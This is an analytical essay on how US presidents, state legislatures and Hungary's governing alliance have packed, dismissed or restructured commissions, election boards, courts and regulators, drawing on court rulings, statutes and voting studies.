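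Since 2025 the Trump administration has moved offices out of the Education Department through agreements with other departments. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Former civil servants and union request IG investigation* that former civil servants and a union asked for an investigation into one transfer, to the Labor Department. House Republicans have introduced bills to write the agreements into law, which suggests that they see some legal risk in relying on the agreements alone. Heckman (2026) reports in *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag* that members of both parties have objected to the reorganization, while a department spokesperson called it "downright malpractice" to reject the changes before they could show results. Education is a department with a single head, but a president could try the same method on a commission, leaving its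 members in place while other people did its work.

For commissions, though, the administration has mostly relied on dismissals. Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, Michigan Public reports. He dismissed all three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025. The administration's 2026 budget proposals would have folded that commission into the Department of Health and Human Services. A federal judge reinstated the three members in June, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. Folding the commission into the department would take an act of Congress, but the dismissals had already changed who controlled it.

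### Why a president now rarely needs to pack

*Trump v. Slaughter* made at-will removal the normal rule. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who wields it must answer to the president, who can fire them at any time. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and the Court treated all three as executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of commissions at will. The same reasoning would very likely cover a federal board that could order an AI company to stop work.

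The FTC shows how much easier it is to dismiss members than to pack a commission. In January 2025 Democrats had a 3–2 majority. The outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as is customary, which left two members on each side. Dismissing one Democrat would then have given Republicans control, and Trump dismissed both. Adding seats would have required an act of Congress, and unless Congress also raised the cap of three members per party, it would have limited how many Republicans he could add, whereas it doesn't limit dismissals.

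Control gained this way lasts only until the next president, who can dismiss the new members just as easily. Abolishing a commission is harder to reverse, since a successor would need Congress to recreate it. Reorganization authority would therefore still be valuable to a president who wanted to eliminate a commission permanently.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the one exception so far. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its seven governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, five of the nine Supreme Court justices kept her in office while her lawsuit continues. They held that the law entitles a governor to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They also upheld the governors' for-cause protection, because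 the country's first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, had also been independent of the president.

The justices didn't decide whether Trump can remove Cook after a proper hearing. The majority's distinction doesn't look very secure either. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, and Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied *Slaughter* to the Federal Reserve if he had needed to decide the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Other agencies may need a similar founding-era precedent to keep their protection, but few regulate anything that existed then.

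A president would still have reason to pack the Federal Reserve Board. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so only one seat is scheduled to open every two years. A president with three allies among the seven governors would need two new seats for a five-to-four majority. *Cook* limits the president's power to dismiss governors but doesn't stop Congress from restructuring the board, as it did in 1933 and 1935. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that only Congress could remove the governors' protection from dismissal, through legislation, as Bomboy (2026) notes in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

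### What Congress can still do

Congress can take powers back from a commission, break it up or refuse to confirm new members. The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum and supermajority rules for commissions. A quorum rule would stop a commission from acting with too few members, giving the Senate some leverage because it could refuse to confirm new ones. A supermajority rule would force the president's party to win over at least one member from outside it. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

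Quorum and supermajority rules protect a board less than they appear to when the president can dismiss members at will. A quorum rule lets a president shut a board down by firing enough members. The National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases, and when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, only two remained, so the board couldn't issue decisions for months. A supermajority rule offers no protection if it counts only the members present, because two remaining Republicans can meet it by voting together.

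Congress could fix that second problem by requiring a fixed number of votes, no matter how many seats are empty. If the FTC needed four votes to act, a party limited to three seats could never act alone, even if the president dismissed everyone else. The president would have to keep at least one member from outside the party, whom the Senate would have to confirm. But the president could pick someone sympathetic and dismiss them after the first vote the president disliked.

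The president could also veto any such rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a law that reduced the commissions' powers, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to take back powers it had granted by simple majority. A president would probably also veto a law that made those powers harder for the president to use.

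## How have US legislatures remade commissions and election boards?

Unlike presidents, state legislatures can abolish a commission themselves, and they have passed bills to remake boards since before the Civil War.

The crudest method was what nineteenth-century Americans called a "ripper bill", which abolished a local office or board and gave its work to a new one chosen by someone else. This removed the old officials without anyone having to accuse them of anything. In 1857 New York's Republican legislature replaced the police forces of New York City and Brooklyn with a single force under commissioners chosen by the governor. New York City's Democratic mayor, Fernando Wood, kept his own police going, and the two forces fought at City Hall before the state's highest court upheld the law.

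Some states later restricted the practice. Pennsylvania's 1874 constitution barred the legislature from handing city functions to special commissions. A New Jersey act ended the offices of all city commissioners the legislature had appointed. In 1878 the Supreme Court of New Jersey found the act's purpose unmistakable. These limits protected cities but not a state's own boards.

### When is an abolition a sham?

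A legislature can normally abolish an office it created, but some state courts rejected abolitions that merely replaced the officeholder. In North Carolina, the legislature couldn't remove an officer by claiming to abolish an office that in effect continued. In *State Prison of N. C. v. Day* (1899), the court had to decide whether the legislature had really abolished the post of prison superintendent or had only transferred its duties and pay. The court sided with the superintendent.

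Courts that found a sham mostly relied on the statute itself rather than evidence of legislators' intentions. In Connecticut, a single act repealed the law creating New Haven County's commissioners and set up the same board with the same powers. The court held that the old commissioners had never been out of office, because no time had passed between the repeal and the re-enactment. Tennessee's courts looked at who took over the duties. The legislature could abolish two of Memphis's four circuit and chancery courts, since the other two could take their cases, but it couldn't abolish a county judge's office and give its duties to a chairman.

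Other courts were far more lenient. In *State v. Burris*, the legislature abolished the office of state detective on March 12, 1901, and re-established it on March 15. The detective called this a roundabout way of cutting his salary. The court found no evidence of bad faith and doubted that it could inquire into the legislature's motives at all. In *O'Connor v. Greene* (1940), a case about a village board, a New York Supreme Court judge required good faith but presumed it, so an ousted officer had to allege and prove bad faith. A careful drafter can satisfy most of these tests by leaving a gap of a few days or changing the new body's duties a little.

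The doctrine was also unpopular with legislators. In 1901 North Carolina's House impeached two justices for ordering the state to pay an officeholder whom the legislature had tried to oust. The Senate acquitted them, but in *Mial v. Ellington* (1903) the Supreme Court of North Carolina overruled the old precedent and held that an officer has no property or contract right in a post the legislature created. When legislators tried to remake the state's elections board a century later, the lawsuits therefore concerned the governor's powers and hardly addressed the members' right to finish their terms.

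### Two federal boards

Congress has restructured boards too, and two of its laws changed both the composition rules and the people.

| Body | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board (Banking Act of 1935) | 8 members: 6 presidential appointees with 12-year terms, plus the Treasury secretary and the comptroller of the currency | 7 presidential appointees with staggered 14-year terms |
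| Commission on Civil Rights (1983) | 6 presidential appointees without fixed terms, at most 3 from one party | 8 members with six-year terms, 4 chosen by the president and 4 by Congress, at most 4 from one party |

The 1935 act made the Federal Reserve more independent in the long run by taking two of the president's own officials off the board, a change that Senator Carter Glass, a former Treasury secretary, had pressed for. But the act also ended the terms of all six appointed members in early 1936, and Roosevelt kept only two of them. It moved decisions on buying and selling government bonds from a committee of the regional reserve banks' heads to one on which the board has seven of the twelve votes.

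The civil rights law came out of a fight over President Reagan's dismissal of three commissioners who had criticized his policies. He fired them in October 1983, and a federal judge ordered two of them reinstated. Congress and the White House then agreed on a new commission whose members could be removed only for cause, and split the appointments equally between them. Civil rights groups believed they also had a promise that two Republican critics of Reagan would keep their seats. The White House denied making one, the two lost their seats, and the new commission had a majority much closer to Reagan's views. In January 1984 it condemned a promotion quota in Detroit's police force, reversing the old commission's position. The equal split survived because Congress had written it into the statute, but the understanding about who would serve was not in the statute and did not hold.

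### North Carolina's first four attempts

From 1901 North Carolina's governor appointed a five-member State Board of Elections, with no more than three members from one party. In practice the governor's party held three seats and the other party two. In November 2016 Roy Cooper, a Democrat, won the governorship while Republicans controlled the legislature. The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by Cooper's Democratic successor, Josh Stein, counts six attempts in nine years to take control of the board from the governor.

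In December 2016, before Governor Roy Cooper took office, North Carolina's legislature passed a law merging the state elections board with the ethics commission. The governor and the legislature would each choose four of the new body's eight members. A trial court struck down the law. In 2017 the legislature passed another that let the governor appoint all eight members, but only from lists provided by the two parties, four from each.

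The 2017 law led to *Cooper v. Berger*, which the state Supreme Court decided in January 2018. The court voted four to three for Cooper along party lines, according to Carolina Journal, although a trial panel of two Democrats and one Republican had unanimously ruled for the legislature. The majority reasoned that the governor has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and so needs enough control over the officials who execute them. It said courts should assess that control by considering together the governor's powers to appoint, supervise and remove those officials. The law failed because it gave half the seats to people who probably opposed the governor's policies and because it kept the existing executive director in place.

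Comello, writing for the conservative Civitas Institute, answered that the old rules had already made the governor appoint at least two likely opponents. They had, but the governor's side still has a majority when two of five members are opponents, while four opponents on a board of eight can block any decision. The better argument for an even split is that neither party should be able to run elections without the other's consent, but a tied board can miss election deadlines.

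In a footnote that mattered later, the court took no position on executive departments headed by elected officials other than the governor. North Carolina's Council of State consists of ten elected executive officials, including the governor, the treasurer and the auditor.

The legislature responded in February 2018 by adding a ninth member who belonged to neither major party. A trial panel then held that the Supreme Court had voided only part of the 2017 law, which left the merged agency in place for the time being, Chapelboro reported. That summer, legislators proposed a constitutional amendment to establish an eight-member board that the courts could not strike down. Another panel rejected the nine-member board in October, and voters defeated the amendment in November by 62% to 38%.

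These disputes disrupted the board's work. Cooper refused to fill the eight-member board while he was suing over it, so the state had no board members for months. The nine-member board served for most of 2018 and was investigating absentee-ballot fraud in a congressional race when the court's ruling dissolved it on December 28. The legislature restored a five-member board, which took over at the end of January and ordered a new election.

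### From the governor to the auditor

In October 2023, North Carolina's legislature overrode Democratic Governor Roy Cooper's veto and gave itself all the appointments to an eight-member elections board. A trial panel blocked the law before it took effect. In November 2024, Republicans lost the supermajority they needed to override vetoes, Democrat Josh Stein won the governorship, and Republican Dave Boliek won the race for state auditor. Before the new legislature met, the outgoing one passed an act whose title began with "Disaster Recovery". The act moved the governor's power over the elections board to the auditor and ended the sitting members' terms in April 2025, two years early.

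| Law or proposal | Members | Selector | Party split | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 rules | 5 | Governor | At most 3 from one party | In force until the 2016–2018 changes |
| December 2016 | 8 | Governor 4, legislature 4 | 4–4 | Trial court struck it down |
| 2017 | 8 | Governor, from party lists | 4–4 | Supreme Court struck it down |
| February 2018 | 9 | Governor, from party lists, plus one nominee of the other eight | 4–4–1 | Sat in 2018 until courts ended it |
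| 2018 amendment | 8 | Governor, from legislative leaders' lists | 4–4 | Voters rejected it |
| December 2018 | 5 | Governor, from party lists | At most 3 from one party | In force until April 2025 |
| 2023 | 8 | Legislative leaders | 4–4 | Trial court blocked it |
| December 2024 | 5 | State auditor | At most 3 from one party, now 3–2 Republican | In force, appeal pending |

The table makes it hard to believe that bipartisanship was ever the main aim. For eight years Republican legislators argued for evenly split boards, but once a Republican held an office that could make the appointments, they went back to five seats and a one-party majority. The 2024 law also affected county boards. Each of the state's 100 counties has a five-member elections board with two members from each party and a chair. The auditor now picks the chairs, so one appointment per county was enough to change the majority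 on every board.

The legislature's lawyers argued that the constitution spreads executive power among the ten elected officials and that the auditor's duties "shall be prescribed by law" (WUNC, 2025). A trial panel ruled against them two to one on April 23, 2025. A week later the Court of Appeals suspended that ruling without giving a reason, and the transfer took effect the next day.

In May, the Supreme Court of North Carolina left the transfer in place in *Stein v. Berger* (2025). In an unsigned order, the court didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, but it faulted the trial panel for treating *Cooper v. Berger* as controlling, since a footnote in that 2018 decision had expressly set aside this situation. Justice Richard Dietz, who agreed with the result, thought the real question was whether running elections fits the auditor's core work, because the constitution requires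 the legislature to group executive duties by purpose as far as practicable. Auditors check that others obey the law, which might suit elections, but they usually don't run the agencies they check. Dietz called it a close question. He also thought the Court of Appeals should have left things as they were during the appeal, but by then Boliek had appointed a new board, which was hiring staff.

Justice Anita Earls, dissenting, objected that "no one calls their accountant to protect their right to vote." Her stronger point was that the legislature's argument has no obvious limit. If legislators can move any duty among elected officials after an election, they can give nearly all executive power to officials from their own party. Lawyers for North Carolina Governor Stein made the same argument in the *Governor's Appellee Brief* (2025), suggesting that the legislature could next move transport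 laws to the labor commissioner. Dietz's test would at least rule out that example.

On September 16, 2026, the Court of Appeals upheld the law by two votes to one, again along party lines. The majority wrote that any Council of State member could do the job because "policy preferences have no role in the administration of election laws". The Supreme Court relied on the opposite assumption in 2018. The majority's view is also hard to reconcile with the effort both parties have put into deciding who appoints the board.

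Stein has taken the case to the state Supreme Court, according to Law360's *NC Gov. Hauls Election Board Appointment Fight To Top Court*. His chances look poor because Republicans still hold a 5–2 majority there, even though Earls, a Democrat, kept her seat in November (Law360, *Justice Earls Keeps NC Supreme Court Seat In Win For Dems*). In *Cooper v. Berger*, a commentary on the 2018 decision, Worrell and Branch, who had chaired the merged board in 2017, expected the governor's powers to keep growing. They were wrong because they assumed the court's majority would last, but Republicans won control in 2022.

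### Has the new board decided differently?

The new majority has tightened the rules on absentee ballots, made it easier to reject votes and repeatedly refused an early voting site at the country's largest historically Black college, all in party-line votes, according to Saksa (2026) in *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers' scheme to maintain GOP control*. Saksa writes for Democracy Docket, a site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, and the article is openly hostile to the takeover. But the party-line votes are good evidence that changing who picks the board's members mattered, because the same votes would have gone the other way with three Democrats and two Republicans.

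Boliek denies that election administration has become political. In the North Carolina State Auditor's Office's *Statement on Veto of House Bill 958* (2026), he pointed out that voters had more early voting sites and hours in the March 2026 primary than in the May 2022 one. This is evidence against any claim that the board has cut early voting overall, but it doesn't address complaints about where the sites are, since the statewide total can rise even if a particular campus has no site.

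### Wisconsin and Georgia

In 2016 Wisconsin replaced a board of former judges with two commissions of party appointees, one for elections and one for ethics. The old board, called the Government Accountability Board, had overseen both since 2008, and the governor appointed its six members from a list drawn up by sitting judges. Republicans turned against the board after it took part in an investigation of Governor Scott Walker's campaign and allied groups. They said its staff were partisan and unaccountable, and Democrats replied that Republicans were punishing an agency for doing its job. The new elections commission has six members. The legislature's four party leaders each appoint one, and the governor appoints two former local clerks, one from each party's list.

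This is close to what North Carolina's legislators kept proposing. Neither party can capture the commission by winning an election, but either can block it, because it needs four votes to act. In 2019 it deadlocked over whether to remove more than 200,000 voters who might have moved, so the voters stayed on the rolls. In 2023 the three Democrats abstained from a vote to reappoint the commission's administrator, Meagan Wolfe, because a successful vote would have sent her appointment to a Republican Senate that wanted her out. She stayed past the end of her term, which the state Supreme Court later allowed. The old board of judges had no built-in tie between parties and was arguably the better design, but it was easy to abolish because neither party had its own appointees there to defend.

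In 2021 Georgia changed just one seat on its five-member State Election Board. The elected secretary of state had chaired the board, and each house of the legislature and each major party had chosen one other member. The secretary, Brad Raffensperger, had refused President Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse the 2020 result. That spring the Republican legislature took away his vote and gave the chair to someone elected by the legislature, or appointed by the governor when the legislature wasn't in session. Supporters said a nonpartisan chair would make the board more accountable. Critics saw the change as revenge on Raffensperger and noted that legislators could now choose three of the five voting members.

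In 2024 the board did change course. It voted three to two to make county officials conduct a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying results and count ballots by hand on election night. The state Supreme Court struck down both rules and two others in 2025 because the board had exceeded its powers. The three votes in favor came from the members chosen by the House, the Senate and the Republican Party, all of whom held seats that existed before the 2021 law. The new chair, whom the governor had appointed, voted against the rules, and Raffensperger opposed them too. Georgia's legislators did not need to restructure the board to get that majority, because they and their party already appointed three of the five members and only had to choose different people.

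## How did Hungary's governing party gain control of the Constitutional Court after 2010?

Ordinary statutes set the number of seats on most of the American boards and who filled them. Hungary's Constitutional Court looked much safer, because the constitution fixed the number of judges and how parliament chose them, and amending it took two-thirds of parliament. In April 2010, an alliance of Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and the smaller Christian Democrats won slightly more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Three years later, the alliance had picked a majority of the Court's judges without the opposition's consent.

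### Two vetoes

The Court began work in January 1990, during the transition from communism, and stands outside the ordinary court system. It could strike down any law, and anyone could ask it to, even if the law didn't affect them. Hungary has a single-chamber parliament, no federal states and a weak president. *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth, 2011) explains that this made the Court the main check on a governing majority.

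The constitution provided for eleven judges, who served nine-year terms and could be re-elected once. Under the old clause, translated in Leiden University's *Hungary*, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated candidates, and two-thirds of parliament then had to elect them. Large and small parties had an equal say on the committee, and the final vote gave the opposition a second veto whenever it held more than a third of the seats.

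In practice the two sides traded seats. Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, counts only two or three judges who were ever candidates of all the parties. Of the nine judges sitting in mid-2010, the left had nominated four and the right four, and one was a compromise. Each side could still reject the other's most partisan candidates, but this could lead to deadlock. According to Halmai's *Dismantling Constitutional Review in Hungary*, two seats had stood empty for two years because the parties couldn't agree.

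The 2010 election removed only the second veto. The alliance won 263 of the 386 seats with 53% of the vote, five more than the 258 it needed to elect judges. But it made up only two of the five party groups in the new parliament, so under the old rule it would have had two of the five votes on the nominating committee and needed at least one opposition party. It got round this by rewriting the committee rule, which took the same 258 votes and didn't require a referendum or a second vote by a later parliament.

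A coalition that governed from 1994 to 1998 with two-thirds of the seats had tried to bind its successors by adding a clause that required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for preparing a new constitution. The new majority repealed that clause by a two-thirds vote in July 2010. The political theorist Andrew Arato argued that a two-thirds vote couldn't repeal a four-fifths rule, but the clause didn't require four-fifths for its own repeal.

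### The steps from 2010 to 2013

The alliance changed the nomination rule a year before it added any seats. In its own short history, the Constitutional Court of Hungary dates the new rules on nomination and budget cases to 2010 and the new seats to 2011.

In June 2010 parliament changed the nomination rule so that each party's share of the committee matched its share of parliament, which let the alliance nominate judges alone as well as elect them. President László Sólyom, who had been the Court's first president, vetoed the change, and parliament passed it again unaltered, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Comments on the Response of the Hungarian Government Concerning the Opinion* (2012). In July the alliance filled the two empty seats with István Stumpf, a minister in Orbán's first government, and Mihály Bihari, a former president of the Court whom the Socialists had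 originally nominated.

The government next limited the Court's power to review budget and tax laws. In October 2010 the Court unanimously struck down a 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. The tax applied to payments made since the start of the year and affected teachers and doctors as well as senior officials. On the day of the ruling, the government proposed a constitutional amendment to bar the Court from reviewing such laws. After protests it settled for a narrower version, which passed in November. The Court could now review budget and tax laws only for breaches of the rights to life and dignity, protection of personal data, freedom of thought and religion, and citizenship.

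The government had a respectable argument that judges without political responsibility shouldn't make budget policy in a financial crisis. Kovács and Tóth accept that the problem was real, but point out that the list left out property rights and the other grounds on which the Court had annulled financial laws. The new constitution then kept the limit for as long as public debt exceeded half of national output. The judges did find one ground they could still use, the right to dignity, and in May 2011 they relied on it to strike down a second version of the tax, which applied retroactively to 2005.

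In April 2011, the alliance adopted a new constitution that raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen. The new constitution wasn't due to take effect until January 2012, so parliament also amended the old one, elected five judges in June and had them start on September 1. Szente thinks the hurry kept the old Court from deciding some sensitive cases and from electing its own president for another three years. Parliament now chose the Court's president, who would serve until their term as a judge ended.

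New judges also got twelve-year terms instead of nine, and could no longer be re-elected. The ban on re-election was an improvement because it removed the incentive to seek reappointment. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Opinion on the new Constitutional Court Act of Hungary* (2012) welcomes the ban, even though it criticizes most of the new rules. But a twelve-year term spans three parliaments, so the alliance's judges could easily outlast its majority.

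The same opinion warns about a less conspicuous change. If parliament fails to elect a successor in time, the outgoing judge now stays in office until it does. This prevents the vacancies that occurred under the old system, but it also lets any party with more than a third of the seats in parliament keep a friendly judge in office indefinitely by refusing to vote for a replacement.

In December 2013 parliament abolished the rule that judges must leave at 70, including for those already serving. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Abolishing the age limit of Constitutional Court judges*, this gave five judges, all chosen by the alliance, between three years and four months and eight years and eight months more in office, for a total of more than 29 years. The same majority had earlier cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, so it seems unlikely that it had a consistent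 view of how old judges should be. A later constitutional amendment, described in CMS's *Hungary unveils operational reforms for Constitutional Court*, reintroduced an age limit.

### When did the majority form?

The alliance had chosen two of the eleven judges, so it would have needed eight new seats for an immediate majority, but it added four. The last column of the table assumes that the same judges left on the same dates but parliament added no seats.

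| Date | What happened | Judges chosen by the alliance | If the Court had stayed at eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Two vacancies filled | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| September 2011 | Four new seats and one vacancy filled | 7 of 15 | 3 of 11 |
| April 2013 | Bihari and an older judge replaced | 8 of 15 | 4 of 11 |
| Autumn 2014 | Three older judges replaced | 11 of 15 | 7 of 11 |
| December 2016 | The last four older judges replaced | 15 of 15 | 11 of 11 |

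The nomination rule was therefore the more important change. On its own, it would have given the alliance a majority in autumn 2014, as older judges' terms ran out. The four extra seats brought that forward by about a year and a half. This still helped the alliance, because in that time the Court upheld several of the alliance's new election rules, including limits on campaign posters.

The nomination rule still let the alliance control who the candidates were after it lost its two-thirds majority in 2015, although it now needed a few outside votes to elect them. In November 2016 parliament elected four judges and a new president of the Court, with 138 of 199 members taking part and the Socialists and the far-right Jobbik party staying away, according to Daily News Hungary's *Parliament elects 4 top court judges, new chief*.

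### Did the new judges vote differently?

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* summarizes a study in which three Hungarian civil-rights groups compared rulings from before and after April 2013. The groups chose 23 rulings from 2011 to 2014 that they could read as responses to the government's policies, on subjects such as elections, the media, the courts, property and human rights. They assessed whether each ruling served the government's probable interests. None of the ten rulings from before the new majority served those interests, but ten of the thirteen later rulings did.

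Chance is unlikely to explain this, since ten favorable rulings spread at random among the 23 would all come after the change only about once in 4,000 tries. Selection is a more serious problem, because the three groups that picked the cases and decided what counted as the government's interest had campaigned against the changes to the Court. The cases before and after April 2013 also dealt with different laws.

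On March 11, 2013, three weeks before the new majority formed, parliament also passed the Fourth Amendment. It added to the constitution several provisions that the Court had annulled, repealed the Court's rulings from before 2012, and barred the Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. The Court could cite this new text when it refused in May to review the Fourth Amendment, and that refusal is one of the ten favorable rulings. The Hungarian Government called the amendment largely technical and said that only 5% of its provisions were new. But that figure counts provisions as existing law even though the Court had just struck them down, and Halmai rightly calls the description misleading.

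The votes of individual judges are better evidence, because judges on the same case apply the same law. Six of the eight judges in the groups' study took the government's side in more than 80% of the cases. Most of them were already dissenting in its favor before April 2013, so the main change was that their side now had a majority.

Szente's 2016 study is less open to the charge of cherry-picking because it covers all 37 divided rulings from 2010 to 2014 in which the full Court reviewed the new majority's laws. The Court doesn't publish its votes, so Szente inferred them from written dissents, and judges who disagreed without writing one count as agreeing. Excluding Bihari, the judges elected under the new rule supported the government's side 81% of the time, while the left's four nominees opposed it 85% of the time. István Balsai, a former member of parliament for the alliance, supported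 the government's side most often (97%), and András Bragyova, a nominee of the left, did so least often (3%).

Szente concludes that judges mostly shared the politics of the party that nominated them. His data can't separate conviction from loyalty or ambition, and he doesn't rule out other influences. Judges nominated by the left may also have been partisan, or they may have been resisting bad laws, many of which international bodies had criticized.

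A narrower comparison within Szente's figures is better evidence of the nomination rule's effect. Three of the judges he scored were nominated by the right before 2010, when the opposition could still block nominees. They supported the government's side in 78%, 43% and 36% of cases, an average of 53%, compared with 81% for the judges the alliance chose alone. Three judges are too few to prove anything, and the judges did not all sit on the same cases. But the gap is what one would expect if the opposition's veto had kept out the right's most partisan candidates.

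The alliance misjudged at least one of its choices, since Stumpf supported it in only 45% of the cases. Spuller, in *Transformation of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, pointed to Stumpf's independence in 2013 as a reason to expect that the new judges wouldn't be party soldiers, but he turned out to be the exception. By April 2013 the Court had eight judges who backed the government more than 70% of the time, because Barnabás Lenkovics, whom the right had nominated before 2010, made up for Stumpf's lower support.

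The evidence is less systematic for the years after 2014. *Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente, 2023) describes rulings but doesn't count votes. For example, the Court put off deciding on a law that made it impossible for the Central European University to stay in Hungary. It first set up a working group, then waited for the European Union's top court to rule, and closed the case in 2021, after the university had moved to Vienna. In 2016, the Court announced that it could review EU law to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity", a concept new to Hungarian law. The alliance had just failed to win a two-thirds majority in parliament for a constitutional amendment against admitting asylum seekers.

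Szente mostly rejects the idea that the new constitution, rather than the new judges, explains such rulings, because the text on basic rights had changed little. His argument seems right for the 2016 ruling, which rested on a concept that parliament didn't write into the constitution until 2018. It is less convincing for budget laws and constitutional amendments, where the text did restrict the judges.

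### The government's defense

The government's best argument is that it followed the rules, because it had the two-thirds of parliament needed to amend the constitution. In 2012 it also told the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that the rules for electing judges hadn't changed and that having more judges made the Court more independent. The first claim is true only of the final vote in parliament, since the nominating committee was new. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union called the second claim cynical. Adding judges can make a court harder to capture, but only if the same people don't choose all of the new ones.

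The alliance also claimed a mandate. Parliament declared in 2010 that the nation had carried out "a successful revolution in the polling booth". The victory entitled the alliance to govern, but a new constitution hadn't been a prominent issue in the campaign. The electoral system had also turned 53% of the votes into 68% of the seats, so the two-thirds rule couldn't reliably force the government and the opposition to agree, as it was meant to.

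The official reason for the four seats was workload. From January 2012, people could challenge a court's judgment before the Constitutional Court, not just the law behind it. Spuller considers this a real gain for individual rights and notes that the original plan after 1989 was for fifteen judges. The Venice Commission's overall view of the 2011 law on the Court was also fairly positive, according to Diritti Comparati's *The Venice Commission on the new Hungarian Constitutional Court Act*. The new complaints did come to dominate the Court's work, making up 511 of 549 cases for 2023, according to the Constitutional Court of Hungary (2024).

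But the same reform ended the public's right to challenge any law, which had brought in about 1,600 petitions a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Court disposes of many complaints at a preliminary stage, but it is far from obvious that the total workload grew. Nor does workload explain why the alliance had to choose all the new judges. The alliance could fairly have answered that the old committee had left two seats empty for two years. A deadline, with an outside selector if the parties missed it, would have solved that problem without giving one side every seat.

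The new complaints also suited the government because, as Kazai (2022) argues in *Constitutional Complaint as Orbán's Tool*, they gave the Court a good justification for turning from checking parliament to supervising other judges.

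## How were Hungary's media, monetary, fiscal and data-protection bodies rebuilt?

Between 2010 and 2013 the alliance also remade the bodies that regulated the media, set interest rates, checked the budget and protected personal data. EU law shields central bankers from dismissal, so the alliance changed who chose the central bank's decision-makers and added seats. It rebuilt the other three bodies, and their members lost their posts.

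| Body | Before | After | Sitting members | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media regulator | Separate telecoms and broadcasting regulators, with party nominees on the broadcasting board | One authority under a head chosen by the prime minister, who also chairs a Media Council of four others elected by two-thirds of parliament | Lost their posts in 2010 | 9 years |
| Monetary Council | 7 members, 4 of them outsiders named by the bank and the prime minister | Up to 9, with parliament electing the outsiders | Served out their terms | 6 years |
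| Fiscal Council | 3 members elected by parliament for 9 years, with their own staff | A chair appointed by the country's president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office, without staff | Lost their posts within two years | 6 years for the chair and governor, 12 for the head of audit |
| Data protection | A commissioner elected by parliament for 6 years | An authority whose head the country's president appoints on the prime minister's nomination | Lost the post 2 years and 9 months early | 9 years |

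### The media regulator

In July 2010 a constitutional amendment allowed new media bodies to be created and made every media law a cardinal law, which parliament can pass or change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Another amendment in December wrote the new National Media and Infocommunications Authority into the constitution and let the prime minister appoint its head to a nine-year term.

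Regulating telecoms and broadcasting together is reasonable, because the same networks now carry both, and Britain had done it in 2003. It is harder to defend the way the alliance filled the Media Council, which could fine newspapers and websites as well as broadcasters. In *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Lundgren and Fischerová (2013) explain that each party had one member on the nominating committee, with a vote weighted by the party's seats. The committee was supposed to seek consensus, but if it failed, two-thirds of the weighted votes were enough. The alliance could therefore nominate and elect all four members alone, as it could with constitutional judges.

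The head of the authority was the only permitted candidate for chair of the Media Council. If parliament refused to elect that person, they would chair it anyway, but without a vote. The governing parties and the opposition each got three seats on the eight-member board of the foundation that ran public broadcasting. The Media Council chose the other two members, including the chair, which gave the governing parties control of the foundation.

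Outside pressure changed the media rules more than it changed who enforced them. According to Kovács and Tóth, the European Commission got Hungary to limit a balanced-coverage requirement to broadcasters, reduce the sanctions on media companies from other EU countries, and soften a ban on offensive content. In 2012 the secretary general of the Council of Europe asked Hungary to separate the posts of head of the media authority and chair of the media council, and to have parliament elect both. The government refused and agreed only to limit the head to one term. In March 2013 it gave the country's president the formal power to appoint the head, still on the prime minister's proposal.

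The head of the media authority serves a single nine-year term, which covers at least two parliamentary elections. The one-term limit does not prevent a head from resigning early, so a successor's term can begin before an election. Mónika Karas, who became head in 2013, resigned in October 2021, almost a year before her term was due to end. Her successor's nine years therefore began before the election of April 2022, which the governing alliance might have lost.

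### The central bank

The governor of the central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), can lose office only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The government disliked the policies of András Simor, whose six-year term ran until March 2013. In March 2011 Simor said the government had pressed him to resign, Szakacs and Dunai reported for Reuters. He stayed, so the alliance changed the people around him.

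The Monetary Council, which sets interest rates, then had seven members: the governor, two deputy governors and four outsiders. The bank nominated two of the outsiders and the prime minister nominated the other two, according to XpatLoop's *Fidesz To Change Central Bank Act In Hungary* (2010). At the end of 2010 the alliance gave parliament the power to choose all four outsiders, a few months before their terms ended.

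The terms ended together because an earlier government had packed the Monetary Council. In 2005 parliament let the Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, add four members, a change that Portfolio's *Hungary Parliament approves new Monetary Council member Bánfi* (2005) called controversial. The new members' terms were not staggered, so six years later Gyurcsány's opponents could fill all four seats in a single month.

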